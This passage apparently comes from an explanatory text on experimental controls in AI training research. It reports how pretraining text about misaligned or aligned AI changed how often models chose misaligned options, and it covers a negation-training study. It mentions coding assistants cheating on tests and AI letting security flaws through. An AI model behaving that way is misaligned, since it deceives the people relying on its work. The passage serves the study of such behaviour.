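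Even text that takes no side can change a model's preferences. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues used Reddit posts arguing for one of two options, such as remote or office work, along with neutral passages. In the questions about work, neutral text raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points compared with no text. Posts in favor of remote work therefore had a smaller effect when measured from the neutral baseline than from no text, and posts in favor of office work had a larger one, but the gap between the two kinds of post was 28 points either way. The size of the neutral text's effect is uncertain because it comes from only five work situations.

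### Varying the text from the start of training

Better documents in a finetuning study can't undo a model's exposure to the topic during pretraining. Orrin's pretraining data probably included accounts of coding assistants that cheat on tests, so even the copy without documents has been exposed to the topic. To get a model with much less exposure, researchers have to train one from scratch on text that leaves the topic out.

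Tice and colleagues did this for the behavior of AI systems in general. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The four main models differed in how much of their training text was about AI and in how the AI in that text behaved.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. Only the last two models were trained on the synthetic documents, which covered the situations in the matched questions but not those in the other questions. The last column gives the rate on the matched questions after post-training, with a prompt that identified the model as an AI assistant.

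| Training text | Matched questions | Other questions | Matched, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Filtered to remove most text about AI | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The filter searched for keywords. Some terms, such as "OpenAI" or the name of a computer that kills people in a film, were enough on their own to remove a document. The filter also removed documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "deceives". It flagged 9.3% of the web text, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents they had kept, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

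A keyword filter helps control for exposure because it removes documents on the topic regardless of what they assert. It would remove both an article claiming that a robot deceives people and one claiming that it never does. The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models therefore comes closest to isolating the effect of exposure. Before post-training, exposure to ordinary writing about AI raised the share of misaligned answers by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 points on the others.

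Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models still doesn't measure the effect of neutral exposure. Tice and colleagues suspect that much of what people write about AI portrays it as dangerous, so the unfiltered text probably had a negative slant. The filter also removed many harmless documents, including a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics, and technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most common reasons for removal. The filtered model may therefore have known less about AI assistants. But a model that guessed between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so ignorance alone would not explain a fall to 31%.

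The two models trained on synthetic documents can be compared with each other because their documents describe the same situations in the same kinds of document, so the effects of exposure and format largely cancel out. The difference of 42 points on the matched questions is the effect of how the AI in the documents behaves. Comparing either model with the unfiltered one mixes this effect with those of exposure and format, because Tice and colleagues did not train a model on synthetic documents about an unrelated subject or on documents that describe the situations without reporting what the AI did.

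The missing groups matter because indirect estimates of the effect of exposure conflict. If the two kinds of document had equal and opposite slants, averaging the two scores, 51% and 9%, would cancel the slants and leave the effect of topic and format. The average is 30%, about 15 points below the unfiltered model's score, but the filtering comparison suggests that exposure raises the score by 14 points. The documents about aligned AI may have been more persuasive, or the model may already have learned most of what the documents about misaligned AI contained.

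A separate test by Tice and colleagues partly substitutes for the missing format control. They trained models on fiction with admirable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about high-stakes situations did, so adding just any text with a well-behaved AI in it was not enough to get the larger reduction. However, much of a story is plot and scenery, so the two corpora differed in more than their subject.

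### A check on adding effects

Tice and colleagues also added the documents about aligned AI to the filtered text, which lets us test whether the effects of exposure and slant are additive. The table gives misaligned choices on the matched questions before post-training.

| | Without aligned documents | With aligned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| Filtered text | 30.9% | 4.2% |

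Filtering lowered the score by 13.8 points without the aligned documents and by 5 points with them. The two reductions could not have been equal, because the score with the aligned documents was only 9.2% before filtering (right column), so the effects do not add up in points. They look more similar in odds. Ordinary writing about AI multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by 1.8 without the aligned documents and by 2.3 with them. On the other questions, the factors were 2.4 and 1.5, so the effect is only roughly constant when measured in odds.

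The effect of the documents also depended on when the models were trained on them. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout its training chose the misaligned option 51% of the time before post-training and 27% afterwards. Another model was trained on about a tenth as many of these documents, all in the last billion tokens before post-training. It chose the misaligned option 74% of the time before post-training and 48% afterwards. The unfiltered model chose it 41% of the time after post-training, so the documents left the final model better or worse than the unfiltered one depending on their timing. Finetuning Orrin on documents resembles the late case, so results from text spread through pretraining may not apply to it.

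Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each kind of text, at a cost of about $35,000 each. Their error bars, mostly 1 or 2 points, reflect differences between versions of the prompt, not between training runs. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the 42-point gap, but they could explain the rise from 45% to 51%. That rise also did not appear on the other questions, where both models scored 40%.

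Every denial in the synthetic documents came with a description of what the AI did instead. Documents about aligned AI explained why the AI would not take the bad action and described the good one it took, while documents about misaligned AI did the reverse. For example, one document about an aligned AI that reviews code said that the AI did not consider letting a security flaw through and that it reported the flaw. Because both corpora paired denials with descriptions, comparing their effects can't show what a sentence like "AI systems do not deceive people" would do on its own.

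### A balanced corpus and a generic control

Tan and Blanco's study of negation included a balanced comparison and a control for extra training. To remove the difference in variety that complicated their main result, they took the six most frequent expressions of each type and used 10,476 samples of each. Prefixes and suffixes, as in "unable," still gave the best score on questions about negated text in all four models. Their lead over single words such as "not" ranged from 0.3 to 4 points, and their lead over longer phrases was as small as 0.1. Variety therefore does not fully explain the original result, though some of these leads are too small to mean much.

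To test the effect of further training in general, the researchers trained other copies on the same amount of text without negations. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The last two columns compare the original training on prefixes and suffixes with each baseline.

| Model | No further training | Generic training | Prefixes and suffixes | Gain over no training | Gain over generic training |
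|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8 | 46.0 | 50.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 63.9 | 68.0 | +13.9 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 32.3 | 50.1 | +1.5 | +17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9 | 51.8 | 59.6 | +0.7 | +7.8 |

RoBERTa gained about four times as much from negation training as BERT when the baseline was no further training, but the two gained the same amount when the baseline was generic training. Generic training lowered the scores of three models on this test but raised RoBERTa's by 9.8 points, about 70% of its total improvement, so Tan and Blanco's conclusion that generic training makes models worse does not hold for RoBERTa. For the smaller Llama, most of the 17.8-point advantage of negation training over generic training comes from the drop that generic training caused.

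The generic control changed the task as well as the text. Its copies learned to predict whether one sentence follows another, while the other copies learned to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation. The difference between them could come from the task, the text or both. A closer control would have kept the form of the task and changed its subject, for example by having the copies predict whether the next sentence contains a number. Similarly, the text used to train Orrin's off-topic copy should have the same format as the denying copy's. If the company trained the off-topic copy on conversations and the denying copy on articles, the 1 point attributed to format would not be the effect of the denying copy's format.
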